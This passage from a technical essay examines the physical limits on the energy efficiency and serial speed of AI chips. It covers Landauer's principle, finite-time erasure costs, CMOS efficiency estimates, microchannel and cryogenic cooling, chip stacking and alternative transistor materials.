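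Bennett concedes to Earman and Norton that Landauer's principle follows from the second law, so it can't serve as an independent proof that the demon fails. For chip design, this makes the principle more secure, since a chip that broke it would also break the second law. Some disagreement remains over which of the demon's steps must produce entropy. *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement, Not Erasure* (2025) argues that it is measurement. If that were correct, avoiding erasure wouldn't be enough to avoid the heat.

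Experiments support the principle for very slow erasure. Physicists have tested it with trapped particles, an electrical circuit, tiny magnets and a single ion, and in several of these experiments the heat given off was close to the minimum.

### Reliability

A bit also has to stay where the computer puts it. Random thermal motion can push an electron over an energy barrier of height *E* with a probability of roughly

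*p* ≈ e^(−*E*/*kT*)

A switch at the Landauer limit has an error rate of 50 percent, and a large chip needs a far lower one. Suppose a tenth of the H100's 80 billion transistors switch in each cycle at 1.83 GHz. The chip then performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switching operations per second, so one error per year would mean one error in about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. For that error rate, the energy barrier in each transistor has to be about 61 *kT*, or 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, which is nearly 90 times the Landauer limit.

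The energy barrier grows slowly as errors become rarer, because it depends on the logarithm of the error rate. Making errors a thousand times rarer adds only about 7 *kT*. Ordinary CMOS circuits lose nearly all of this stored energy as heat each time they switch, though Lent argued that a circuit doesn't have to.

### Finishing in finite time

Landauer's minimum assumes that the machine erases the bit infinitely slowly. Proesmans, Ehrich and Bechhoefer (2020), in *Finite-time Landauer principle*, published in *Physical Review Letters*, calculated the extra cost of a deadline. They modelled a bit as the position of a small particle that surrounding molecules jostle about. If *W* is the least work needed to erase it in a time *τ*, then

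ln 2 + *σ*²/(2*Dτ*) ≤ *W*/*kT* ≤ ln 2 + 2*σ*²/(*Dτ*)

where *σ*² is the variance of the particle's position and *D* measures how quickly it diffuses. The ratio *σ*²/*D* is roughly how long the particle would take to wander across the bit unaided. Erasing the bit in that time costs between 0.5 and 2 *kT* on top of the Landauer limit, and erasing it ten times faster costs between 5 and 20 *kT*.

The best fast method comes close to the lower figure. It pushes the particle only just over the middle, about half as far as a slow method would, which reduces the energy lost to drag because that loss grows with the square of the distance. Earlier experiments used about three to six times as much extra energy as the best possible method. *Universal Bound on Energy Cost of Bit Reset in Finite Time* (2021) gives a minimum for the extra energy that also depends on how many errors the designer will accept.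 For very fast erasure, *Speed limit for a highly irreversible process and tight finite-time Landauer's bound* (2022) finds that the extra energy rises more steeply than 1/*τ*.

A deadline affects serial and parallel computers differently. *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time computing* (Konopik, Korten and colleagues, 2021) gives the energy of one operation as *kT* ln 2 + *a*/*τ*, where *τ* is the time the operation takes and *a* depends on the device. A serial computer that must finish *N* operations by a fixed time has less time for each one as *N* grows, so its extra energy per operation rises in proportion to *N*. A parallel computer can add processors instead, which keeps the time and energy per operation the same. *Nature Communications* published the work in 2023 as *Fundamental energy cost of finite-time parallelizable computing*.

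Their formula for work that is partly serial and partly parallel is more realistic. When *N* is large and a fraction *s* of the operations must run serially, the extra energy is about *s*² times what it would be if all the operations ran serially. If 5 percent must run serially, the extra energy is about 1/400 as much.

The size of *a* is much less certain. Konopik and colleagues estimate it at about 10⁻²⁰ joule-seconds for electronics by dividing the energy per bit operation of an Intel processor by its clock frequency. This assumes that nearly all of the chip's energy use is due to its speed. But at a fixed voltage, a CMOS gate gives off the same *CV*² per switching cycle whether it runs at a billion cycles a second or one, so the estimate includes heat that a slower clock wouldn't remove.

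The lowest value they found in an experiment was about 10⁻²⁹, for molecular magnets near absolute zero. They suggest that the lowest possible value is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴. If so, the extra heat from computing faster would match the Landauer limit only at about 4 trillion operations per second, done one after another, which is over a thousand times the clock speed of present chips. *Finite-time Landauer principle beyond weak coupling* (Rolandi and Perarnau-Llobet, 2022) suggests that the shortest time in which a bit can be erased is *ħ*/*kT*, about 0.025 picoseconds at room temperature. Neither limit is what holds back present clock speeds.

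For some memory, erasing faster may even save energy. Basile and Proesmans (2024), in *Learning optimal erasure of a Static Random Access Memory*, simulated a cell of the fast memory used in processors. Current leaks through the cell constantly, so a slower erasure wastes more energy. In their model, the extra heat fell steadily as erasure got faster and levelled off at about 4 *kT*. Erasing ten times faster required only about 0.07 volts more on a control line.

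The usual 1/*τ* penalty assumes a limit on how often electrons can hop in and out of the cell, and a higher control voltage raises that rate exponentially. But the model takes the control voltages as given and leaves out the heat from charging the wires that carry them. On a real chip, charging those wires uses a lot of energy.

### What silicon chips could reach

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated how far conventional chips could improve once reliability and wires are included. They considered 4-bit operations, which use very little energy and are precise enough for some AI work. Their model has two terms:

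energy per FLOP = *Q* × *N*ₛ + *c* × *L* × *N*w × *V*²

The first term is the energy of one switch, *Q*, times the number of switches per FLOP, *N*ₛ. The second is the energy that goes into wires, which equals the capacitance per metre of wire, *c*, times the average wire length, *L*, times the number of wires charged per FLOP, *N*w, times the square of the supply voltage, *V*.

| Quantity | Range |
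|---|---|
| Energy per switch, *Q* | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ J |
| Switches per FLOP, *N*ₛ | 30 to 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance, *c* | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre |
| Average wire length, *L* | 12.5 to 190 nm |
| Wires charged per FLOP, *N*w | 30 to 3,000 |
| Supply voltage, *V* | 0.1 to 0.6 V |

The energy per switch comes from earlier papers that account for reliability. Ho and colleagues give *kT* ln 2 at 300 K as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, but that is the value of *kT*, and the correct figure is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The error doesn't affect their answer because their range for *Q* doesn't depend on it.

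The estimate of the number of switches starts with a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. This circuit needs about 368 transistors, which the estimate reduces to 300 to allow for a better design. If a tenth of them switch in each multiplication, that makes 30 switches. The upper figure of 3,000 assumes that every transistor switches and that control circuits multiply the total by ten. An overhead of this size seems realistic based on the H100, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit FLOP it completes per cycle. Even if only a third of them work on 16-bit arithmetic, that is about ten times what a bare multiplier should need.

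Wire capacitance has hardly changed in 15 years, but the low end of the range assumes a tenfold improvement. The wire lengths are five times the spacing between transistors, which Ho and colleagues assume will shrink from today's 48 nanometres to between 38 and 2.5. They count only wires inside the arithmetic circuits. Moving data farther takes much more energy. By their figures, fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 picojoules today, roughly 30 times the energy of a 16-bit FLOP. The result is therefore an optimistic limit for programs that often fetch data.

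The model leaves out leakage. Based on a published figure for older, flat transistors, 80 billion of them would leak 520 watts, most of the H100's 700. In the 2010s, chipmakers switched to FinFETs, transistors whose control terminal wraps around the channel on three sides. Based on a published figure for those, the whole chip would leak only about 0.01 watts. Ho and colleagues expect leakage to fall further and to stay well below the switching energy, provided the voltage doesn't go too low.

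The midpoints of the ranges on a logarithmic scale give about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per FLOP for the switches and nearly the same for the wires, which together allow about 9 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per joule. Ho and colleagues instead drew values at random from the ranges many times. Their central estimate was lower, at 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per joule, because one of the two terms was often large and made up most of the total energy. Their results had a spread of about 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of five in either direction.

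To compare this limit with the H100, which does about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit FLOPs per joule, Ho and colleagues converted it from 4-bit to 16-bit operations. They divided it by 16, assuming that the energy of a multiplication grows with the square of the number of bits. The result is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per joule, about 200 times the H100's figure. In an online summary, they gave a range of 50 to 1,000 times.

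The estimate covers digital chips that represent data with electric charge, keep memory and processing separate, and turn nearly all the energy they switch into heat. It leaves out analogue computing, data represented by light or electron spin, processing inside the memory, carbon nanotubes and reversible logic. An AI that made one of these practical could get past the limit without breaking any law of physics.

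### The room left above newer chips

Nvidia rates Blackwell Ultra, a GPU it launched in 2025 and was still selling in 2026, at 15 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit FLOPs per second, with a power limit of 1,400 watts. At 16 bits the rating is 2.5 × 10¹⁵. Dividing by the power gives the chip's efficiency, and comparing that with the limit from Ho and colleagues gives the room left:

| Chip and precision | FLOPs per joule | Estimated limit | Room left |
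|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 1.4 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 200 times |
| Blackwell Ultra, 16-bit | 1.8 × 10¹² | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | about 160 times |
| Blackwell Ultra, 4-bit | 1.1 × 10¹³ | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | about 440 times |

The answer depends on precision because Blackwell Ultra does only six times as many 4-bit operations as 16-bit ones for the same power, while the square rule predicts 16 times. Moving data and controlling the chip also use energy, and that energy falls more slowly with precision than the multiplier's does. Both figures for Blackwell Ultra are well within the uncertainty of the original estimate. A chip with twice its 4-bit efficiency could still improve by a factor of about 220.

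Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) use the factor of 200 for present technology, or about 2 orders of magnitude, in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they describe as a rough research note. They then estimate how much more efficient than today's chips a chip at the Landauer limit would be. At that limit, one joule is enough for about 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. They assume 8-bit numbers and about 10 erasures per FLOP, since two 8-bit numbers go in and one comes out. That gives 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs per joule, against about 10¹³ today, so the remaining gain is about 6.5 orders of magnitude.

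The figure for today's efficiency matches Blackwell Ultra at 4 bits, but Nvidia's 8-bit rating for that chip is lower, at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second, or 3.6 × 10¹² per joule. Using the 8-bit rating, so that the precisions match, raises the remaining gain to about 7 orders of magnitude.

Ten erasures per FLOP is harder to defend. It counts only the difference between the inputs and the output, while a conventional multiplier also produces many intermediate results and overwrites them in the next calculation. The multiplier design that Ho and colleagues used, scaled up to 8 bits, has 64 AND gates and 56 adders. Each AND gate produces one bit and each adder produces two, so the circuit has 176 bits to overwrite. To get down to 10, it would have to undo the intermediate steps instead of erasing their results, which is reversible computing. But Davidson and colleagues offer their figure as a limit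 for computers that aren't reversible.

| Assumption, at 8 bits | FLOPs per joule | Orders of magnitude above Blackwell Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| 10 erasures at the Landauer limit | 3.5 × 10¹⁹ | 7.0 |
| 176 erasures at the Landauer limit | 2.0 × 10¹⁸ | 5.7 |
| 176 erasures at 90 times the limit, for reliability | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 3.8 |
| Central estimate of Ho and colleagues, with wires | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 |

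More than half of the 6.5 orders of magnitude therefore depends on machines that recover their switching energy or avoid erasing intermediate results.

### The dispute over the practical floor

Jacob Cannell, who writes online about AI and the brain, argues that the least heat a practical computer can give off is far above Landauer's limit. He was answering Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who had claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than thermodynamics allows. A gap that large would leave an AI plenty of room to outdo the brain with better hardware. Cannell thinks the brain is already close to the limit for a practical 10-watt computer, and that chips are approaching the same limit.

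He argues that a bit needs about 1 electronvolt to be reliable enough to be useful, some 50 times the Landauer limit. By the barrier formula, that energy gives about one error in 10¹⁷. He estimates about 6,000 electronvolts for the equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication in an analogue device like a synapse, where many charged particles together represent one number. Wires add more, and he expects them to account for most of the total.

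DaemonicSigil's *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply posted in 2023, disputes each step of Cannell's argument. A reliable bit needs a lot of stored energy, but a machine can recover most of it before erasing the bit and lose only *kT* ln 2. A designer need not use analogue signals, and a digital 8-bit multiplication could in principle take less than 0.32 electronvolts. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. DaemonicSigil accepts that light may be impractical for short connections on a chip, but sees superconducting wires as a real option. DaemonicSigil's main objection is that Cannell presents engineering difficulties as if they were laws of thermodynamics.

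Cannell replied that he had always meant conventional computers, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. Such computers and their wires do lose all the energy of each bit. Optical parts are too big for most connections on a chip, because the wavelength of light is about a thousand times too long. In a summary quoted in the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, he adds that reversible computers would have to store all their intermediate results and would be very sensitive to noise, whereas an ordinary computer removes small errors at every step.

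The thread's organiser thought DaemonicSigil had retreated to the weaker claim that exotic machines might get past the limits. Other commenters were less convinced by Cannell. One pointed out that a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules to send one signal and then pumps them back, which does not look close to the thermodynamic minimum. Cannell answered that besides sending a bit, a synapse stores a connection strength, multiplies by it and updates it. Another commenter doubted that efficiency matters much, since running a server that used a thousand times as much power as a brain would still cost less than employing someone on the minimum wage.

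DaemonicSigil is right that the energy that makes a bit reliable doesn't have to become heat, and Cannell doesn't claim otherwise for reversible machines. But Cannell's figure is still a good estimate for chips like today's. The central estimate of Ho and colleagues works out at about 5,300 electronvolts for an 8-bit FLOP, close to his 6,000, although they modelled digital circuits and he was estimating the energy use of an analogue one. That agreement supports a practical floor for conventional hardware thousands of times above the thermodynamic one. It doesn't support the claim about the brain, which also depends on how much computing a synapse does.

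### Two hundred times the efficiency, but not the speed

The model of Ho and colleagues gives the same energy for an operation whether it takes a picosecond or a second, but transistors are slow at the voltages needed for the lowest energies.

Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts, while the middle of the model's range is about 0.24 volts. The energy used in the wires is proportional to the square of the voltage, so this reduction alone makes the wires about eight times more efficient. But 0.24 volts is below the threshold voltage of many transistors, so they never turn on fully. Below the threshold, the current falls exponentially as the voltage is lowered, as in the transistor equation that Basile and Proesmans use.

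If a chip already runs at its threshold of 0.3 volts, lowering the supply to 0.2 volts cuts the energy of each switch by a factor of 2.25. If the current falls tenfold for every 80 millivolts, it drops by a factor of about 18. Each gate also has a third less charge to move, so its delay rises by a factor of about 12 rather than 18. A long chain of reasoning would then take about 12 times as long.

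The problem is much worse at the low end of the model's voltage range. At 0.1 volts, even an ideal transistor carries only about 46 times as much current when on as when off. If it also had the very low leakage that Ho and colleagues hope for, its on-current would be so small that charging a typical wire in their model would take about 2 microseconds, compared with about 8 picoseconds for a gate in a modern chip. A designer could speed up the transistor by letting more current leak, but then the leakage would be too large to ignore. Because of this tradeoff, calculations cited by Ho and colleagues put the most efficient voltage near 0.2 volts. They also cite another argument that practical chips need at least 0.5 volts.

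Better efficiency can still increase serial speed somewhat. Suppose smaller transistors and shorter wires cut the energy of every step by a factor of 200 at the present voltage and clock speed. A designer could run 200 times as many operations in parallel for the same heat, but a single chain of steps would run no faster. Or the designer could keep the number of circuits fixed and raise the clock speed. If power rises with the cube of frequency, the clock could run about 5.8 times as fast (the cube root of 200) for the same heat.

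At that speed, each step would use about 34 times as much energy as before the clock speed increased, leaving only a sixfold gain in efficiency. The 5.8-fold increase in clock speed also depends on raising the voltage in proportion, from today's 0.7 volts to about 4, which would destroy transistors of the size in the model.

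## How much speed can better cooling buy?

A chip with better cooling can use more power without overheating, and some of that power can go into a faster clock. But under the cube rule, removing ten times as much heat allows only about 2.15 times the clock frequency.

### From the transistor to the water

A chip's transistors sit in a thin layer on one face of the silicon. In a typical AI chip, their heat passes through the rest of the silicon, a soft filler called thermal interface material, a metal lid and a second layer of filler. It then reaches a cold plate, a metal block with water running through it. Heat flows only from hot to cold, so each layer has to be hotter on the transistor side than on the water side, and this temperature difference grows in proportion to the heat flowing through the layer.

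Tuckerman and Pease (1981), in *High-Performance Heat Sinking for VLSI*, measure the whole path by its thermal resistance,

*θ* = Δ*T*/*Q*

where Δ*T* is how much hotter the circuit is than the incoming coolant, and *Q* is the heat in watts. The resistances of successive layers add up. A larger chip has a lower resistance because the heat has more area to flow through, so a fair comparison between designs uses *r*, the resistance multiplied by the area. The power density a chip can sustain is then

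power density = Δ*T*/*r*

Suppose a chip can safely reach 95 °C and the water arrives at 45 °C, which allows a rise of 50 °C. The chip can then give off 100 watts per square centimetre if *r* is 0.5 °C·cm²/W, or 500 if *r* is 0.1. Nvidia's H100 gives off about 86, so under the same conditions it needs an *r* of 0.58 or less.

Colder water would also help. At 5 °C, it would allow a temperature rise of 90 °C instead of 50 °C, so the chip could release 1.8 times as much heat. By the cube rule, its clock could then run about 22 percent faster.

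### Channels cut into the silicon

Tuckerman and Pease, at Stanford, wanted to remove the layers between the circuit and the water. They split the thermal resistance into three parts. Conduction through a square centimetre of silicon 0.1 millimetres thick adds only 0.007 °C/W. The water also warms up as it crosses the chip, which adds 0.024 °C/W at a flow of 10 cubic centimetres per second. Most of the rest comes from transferring heat from the solid to the moving water.

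Water next to a wall hardly moves, so heat has to conduct through it to reach the faster flow in the middle of the channel. Halving the channel's width roughly halves this part of the thermal resistance, because the heat has less distance to cover. But water is viscous, so at a given pressure it flows a quarter as fast through a channel half as wide, and it heats up more on the way. For a pressure of about two atmospheres, Tuckerman and Pease calculated that the best width was 57 micrometres, about the width of a human hair.

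Water flowing through channels 50 micrometres wide and 302 deep, etched into the back of a silicon wafer, cooled a heater of one square centimetre on the front. The thermal resistance was 0.090 °C/W, close to the predicted 0.086. At 790 watts, the heater was 71 °C hotter than the incoming water. Some engineers had expected heat transfer to limit arrays of chips to about 20 watts per square centimetre.

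Manufacturers could therefore have known for 45 years how to cool a chip with nine times the power density of an H100. Tuckerman and Pease suggested that designers could use the extra cooling for speed. But their heater was a plain film that warmed the silicon evenly, whereas a processor has hot spots. Putting channels in the chip also makes it harder to manufacture. *A Practical Implementation of Silicon Microchannel Coolers* (Electronics Cooling, 2007) describes a compromise in which a separate silicon cooler is bonded to the chip. This cooler removed over 500 watts per square centimetre in a laboratory.

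van Erp, Soleiman Zadeh Ardebili and colleagues (2020), in *Co-designing electronics with microfluidics for more sustainable cooling*, designed the channels and the electronics together in one piece of material. A manifold feeds water into the channels at many points, so each portion of water travels only a short way. They removed over 1,700 watts per square centimetre with a temperature rise of about 60 °C, which makes *r* about 0.035. Pumping took only 0.57 watts per square centimetre. By comparison, the pressure and flow in the 1981 experiment work out at about 1.8 watts of pumping for less than half the heat.

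The device was a power converter made of gallium nitride on silicon, which handles large currents and does no computing. Lee (2026), in *Device level co integration*, attributes a still higher figure to Ye and colleagues, who removed 2,290 watts per square centimetre from gallium nitride devices on silicon carbide, which conducts heat better than silicon. These devices also handle large currents and do no computing. Nobody has shown cooling like this on a large processor.

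### What data centres use

Chipmakers are moving in the same direction, but more slowly. Nvidia's 2026 data sheet for its Vera Rubin systems specifies liquid cooling throughout, with water arriving at 45 °C. Its performance comparisons assume 1,800 watts per Rubin GPU. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance* gives a later rating of 2,300 watts, which Nvidia has not confirmed in the data sheet.

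Rubin's power is high mainly because the chip is large. It has two main dies (pieces of silicon), each close to the largest a chipmaking machine can print, about 8.6 square centimetres. Spread over both dies, 1,800 watts is about 105 watts per square centimetre, and 2,300 watts is about 134. The H100's figure is 86, so power density has risen much less than total power.

The water is kept warm for efficiency. At 45 °C, it can usually release its heat to the outside air without a chiller, as ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 Rack at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) explains, so more of a data centre's electricity is left for computing. An operator who cared only about the speed of one chain of steps would pay for colder water.

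AMD's newest accelerators also use extra power for parallel work. AMD lists a peak clock of 2.4 GHz for the MI455X, which it launched in July 2026. The previous model, the MI355X, had the same peak clock and used up to 1,400 watts. ServeTheHome's *AMD Instinct MI455X Deep Dive* says the new chip needs more power to deliver its performance, which includes over four times the MI355X's total bandwidth to other chips.

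In 2025, Microsoft tested in-chip cooling by etching channels into the backs of chips and using AI to steer coolant towards the hot spots. Bolgar's *AI chips are getting hotter*, the company's account of the tests, reports that this removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the peak temperature rise inside a GPU by 65 percent. The two figures are consistent, since a 65 percent smaller rise at the same power means thermal resistance fell by a factor of about 2.9. But Microsoft published only relative improvements, as heise online's *Liquid cooling for CPUs* notes, so its results can't be compared directly with the other records.

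In 2025, engineers at TSMC, which manufactures most leading AI chips, described a cooler that sends water directly over the silicon in a package of several chips. Semiconductor Engineering's *Novel Assembly Approaches For 3D Device Stacks* reports that the cooler removed more than 3,000 watts, at up to 250 watts per square centimetre, with 40 °C water. TSMC's *Off-chip Interconnect* summarises less impressive measurements from 2021, in which direct liquid cooling lowered thermal resistance from 0.064 to 0.055 °C/W. That allows 16 percent more heat, or about 5 percent more clock speed. Removing the lid and filler does little unless the water also absorbs heat well.

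In-chip cooling has not yet reached mass production. *Embedded Microfluidic Cooling for Nextgen High-Power Server Architectures* (Cumbie, 2025) describes a project in which HP and Nvidia plan to bond silicon coolers to GPUs using technology from HP's inkjet printers. TrendForce's *TSMC Eyes Chip-Level Microchannel Cooling* (2026) reports that TSMC has microchannels on its research roadmap, and warns that a small mistake in making them could ruin an expensive chip.

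TSMC's projections suggest that designers will use the extra cooling mostly to raise throughput rather than clock speed. A TSMC director expects the power of one package to rise from about 600 watts in 2024 to 4,100 in 2029, nearly sevenfold, while its area grows more than fourfold. Power per unit area would therefore rise by about 60 percent at most, enough for a 17 percent faster clock even if designers used all of the increase for speed.

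### From heat to clock speed

The table applies the cube rule to the measured power densities. It assumes that a processor could use each cooling method as well as the test device did.

| Cooling | Watts per cm² | Heat compared with an H100 | Clock gain by the cube rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, 2025 | 250 | 2.9 times | 1.4 times |
| Bonded silicon cooler, 2007 | 500 | 5.8 times | 1.8 times |
| Tuckerman and Pease, 1981 | 790 | 9.2 times | 2.1 times |
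| van Erp and colleagues, 2020 | 1,700 | 20 times | 2.7 times |

AMD sold the same design in an air-cooled version, the MI350X, and a liquid-cooled one, the MI355X, which allows a rough check of the cube rule. Wccftech's *AMD Instinct MI350 GPU* lists the MI350X at 1,000 watts and 2.2 GHz, and the MI355X at 1,400 watts and 2.4 GHz. The cube rule predicts that a 9 percent faster clock needs 30 percent more power, and AMD allowed 40 percent more. The match is only approximate because the power ratings include memory and the chips don't always run at their peak clock.

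The cube rule is less reliable for large gains. In a chip with a supply of 0.7 volts and a threshold of 0.3 volts, the speedup from ten times the power depends on how the current through the transistors grows with the gap between the two voltages. If the current grows with the square of the gap, the clock can run 3.1 times as fast, at a supply of about 1.25 volts. If it grows only in proportion to the gap, which is closer to the truth for very short transistors, the clock can run 1.5 times as fast, at about 1.8 volts. Transistors as small as those in today's AI chips would wear out quickly at 1.8 volts, however well the chip was cooled.

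### What overclockers have reached

Hobbyists and motherboard makers compete to run ordinary processors as fast as possible, a practice called overclocking. In May 2026 a Chinese overclocker known as wytiwx ran an Intel Core i9-14900KF at 9.206 GHz, cooled with liquid helium, according to heise online's *Record clock speed*. The previous record, from 2024, was 9.118 GHz. Intel's settings let the chip reach 6 GHz in short bursts, so helium at 4 K, extreme voltages and years of practice have raised the clock speed by 53 percent.

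Even that overstates what cooling can do for a working computer. Notebookcheck reports that the record run used only one of the processor's 24 cores, with its power limits removed, and that such speeds last for seconds. Competitors also choose an exceptional chip from many. Plaisier (2024), a member of the team that set the earlier record, lists a processor that tolerates extreme cold among the essentials, since many stop working at such temperatures. The first 9 GHz run had about 100 litres of helium, enough for an hour at best (SkatterBencher, 2022). A week of later attempts failed because the software that certifies records didn't validate the results (SkatterBencher, *First 9.1 GHz CPU Overclock*, 2023).

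With one core running and helium boiling off the chip, the main limit on speed was how fast the transistors and wires could complete a clock cycle without errors, not heat. Better cooling alone probably can't take this design much beyond 1.5 times its normal peak speed.

AI accelerators have more room to speed up because they start at 2.4 GHz. Desktop processors already run 2.5 times faster in normal use, with circuits that do less in each cycle and use much more power per operation. A company could build an AI chip the same way if it valued serial speed enough to give up most of the chip's throughput.

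### Cooling a chip to 77 K

Overclockers also use liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 K (−196 °C). A chip at that temperature can warm up more before reaching its temperature limit, and it also behaves differently.

The largest change is in leakage. Raising a transistor's threshold voltage by about 60 millivolts cuts leakage tenfold at room temperature, while at 77 K a rise of about 15 millivolts is enough. A transistor with a threshold of 0.3 volts would leak almost nothing at 77 K. A manufacturer could instead lower the threshold to about 0.08 volts and keep leakage at its room-temperature level.

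The manufacturer has to make this change when building the chip. An ordinary transistor's threshold rises as it cools, usually by 0.1 volts or more between room temperature and 77 K, which cancels some of the benefit. A threshold of 0.08 volts also leaves little margin for small differences between transistors.

Cooling also lowers the resistance of wires. At 77 K, pure copper has about an eighth of its room-temperature resistance because its atoms vibrate less and deflect fewer electrons. The narrowest wires on a chip improve much less because many of their electrons scatter off the wire's surfaces and the boundaries between copper crystals. If long wires take up 60 picoseconds of a 280-picosecond clock cycle, removing their delay completely would speed up the clock by only 27 percent.

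The ETA10, a commercial supercomputer from 1987, kept its CMOS processors in liquid nitrogen and ran them about twice as fast as the same circuits could run at room temperature. The cold let electrons move more freely through its transistors, which were much longer than today's. In a very short transistor, electrons already travel near their top speed, and cooling raises that speed less, so a modern chip would probably gain less from this effect.

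Liquid nitrogen is also a worse coolant than water for chips with high power density. Above roughly 15 watts per square centimetre, a flat surface boils the nitrogen so fast that a layer of vapour forms and insulates the surface. An H100 gives off nearly six times as much heat per unit area, so it would need a block with a much larger surface, or a forced flow of nitrogen.

### The cost of refrigeration

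Water at 45 °C can lose its heat to the outside air. Heat at 77 K can't, and a refrigerator has to pump it up to room temperature. Thermodynamics sets the least work for each watt removed:

work per watt = (*T*ₕₒₜ − *T*cold)/*T*cold

With the outside at 300 K, an ideal refrigerator needs 2.9 watts of power to remove each watt of heat at 77 K, and 74 watts at 4 K. Real refrigerators need more. A large machine that reached 30 percent of the ideal efficiency would use about 10 watts at 77 K and about 250 at 4 K. At that efficiency, a GPU that gave off 1,800 watts at 77 K would need another 17 kilowatts for its refrigerator.

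Lower voltages can recover some of this. The table starts with the chip that has a 0.7-volt supply and a 0.3-volt threshold, and shows the effect of cooling it to 77 K and lowering the threshold to 0.08 volts. The calculation uses the square-law formula for current, ignores the gains in wires and electron speed, and counts only switching energy. Speeds and energies are relative to the same chip at room temperature.

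| Supply at 77 K | Clock | Energy per step in the chip | Energy per step with refrigeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 V | 2.4 | 1.0 | 10.7 |
| 0.48 V | 1.5 | 0.47 | 5.0 |
| 0.35 V | 0.9 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 0.21 V | 0.35 | 0.09 | 1.0 |

At 0.48 volts, the cold chip is about 50 percent faster and gives off less heat than before, but the whole system uses five times as much electricity per step. The system matches the warm chip's efficiency only at about a third of the speed. If current grows in proportion to the voltage gap, the gain at 0.70 volts is about 1.55 times instead of 2.4.

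An AI developer might still accept the extra electricity use for a few machines that had to finish a long chain of reasoning quickly. The same electricity would produce more total throughput in warm chips. Cooling CMOS to 4 K makes the tradeoff between speed and electricity much worse, and only devices that give off far less heat, such as superconducting circuits, could make such deep cooling worthwhile.

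### Stacked chips

Better cooling could also raise speed by letting designers stack chips. Splitting a flat chip into four stacked layers halves its length and width, and so halves its longest wires. In the 280-picosecond cycle, halving the 60 picoseconds of wire delay would allow a clock 12 percent faster. Stacking memory on a processor also shortens the distance data travels between them.

The heat, however, now has to leave through a quarter of the area. Shorter wires save some energy, but if the total heat stayed the same and the cooling didn't improve, the clock would have to slow to about 63 percent of its original speed under the cube rule, a much larger loss than the gain from shorter wires.

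Heat from the lower layers also has to pass through the upper ones. Suppose each of *n* layers gives off *q* watts per square centimetre. Let *r*₀ be the resistance from the top layer to the coolant and *r*₁ the resistance between neighbouring layers, both multiplied by area. The bottom layer's temperature rise is then

Δ*T* = *nqr*₀ + *qr*₁*n*(*n* − 1)/2

The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, and a better cold plate on top doesn't reduce it. Imec, a Belgian research institute, simulated this effect in a stack of five chips that give off 100 watts each. Semiconductor Engineering reports that the hottest point was far above 500 °C with air cooling, about 250 °C with a cold plate, and 48 °C with coolant flowing between the layers.

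Cooling channels between layers take up space that the stack needs for vertical wires. A group at Georgia Tech runs the wires through silicon pins that stand in the coolant, and has removed more than 300 watts of heat per square centimetre this way. In *Two-phase Liquid Cooling of Vertically Stacked High-Power Chips*, Feng, Tang and colleagues let water boil inside two stacked test chips, because boiling absorbs a lot of heat with little rise in temperature. They removed 126 watts from one chip and 140 from the other, still far below the power of a single large GPU.

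Memory adds another constraint, because it usually has to stay cooler than logic. In imec's simulations, putting the logic on top, near the coolant, kept the logic cooler but heated the memory underneath. With several layers of memory, the memory's temperature limited how much power the logic could use.

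## Could other kinds of device compute faster for the same heat?

Better cooling makes a silicon chip only modestly faster. A different kind of device might do better by switching faster or giving off less heat per switch. Engineers are working on four main candidates: transistors made from other materials, superconducting circuits, circuits that compute with light, and reversible circuits, which recover part of the energy they use. Superconducting circuits have the best chance of making a single chain of steps several times faster, but nobody has built one large enough to run a modern AI.

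### Why a terahertz transistor doesn't make a terahertz processor

Electrons move faster through indium phosphide, a crystal common in radio equipment, than through silicon. In 2014 the defence company Northrop Grumman demonstrated an indium phosphide amplifier that worked at 1 terahertz (a trillion cycles per second), about 300 times the clock frequency of a typical processor.

But an amplifier only has to make a small signal slightly larger, while a logic gate has to switch its output fully between 0 and 1, and about twenty gates may have to switch in turn within one clock cycle. Silicon has a similar gap between amplifier and processor speeds. Its fast transistors already amplify signals at about 300 GHz, while processors run at 3 to 6 GHz.

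In the 280-picosecond clock cycle from earlier, long wires take up 60 picoseconds. If a new material made everything else ten times faster, the cycle would take 82 picoseconds, so the clock would run at about 12 GHz, or 3.4 times as fast. More repeaters could shorten the wire delay, but they would add heat.

Heat is a worse problem for indium phosphide. It has no good counterpart to one of the two transistor types in CMOS, so its fastest logic circuits steer a current that flows all the time. If each gate draws one milliwatt, which is low for such circuits, a chip with the H100's power density of 86 watts per square centimetre could hold only 86,000 gates per square centimetre. The H100 has about 10 billion transistors in the same area. The largest digital circuits in indium phosphide have thousands of transistors. As of 2026, the material is still used mainly in radio and optical communications.

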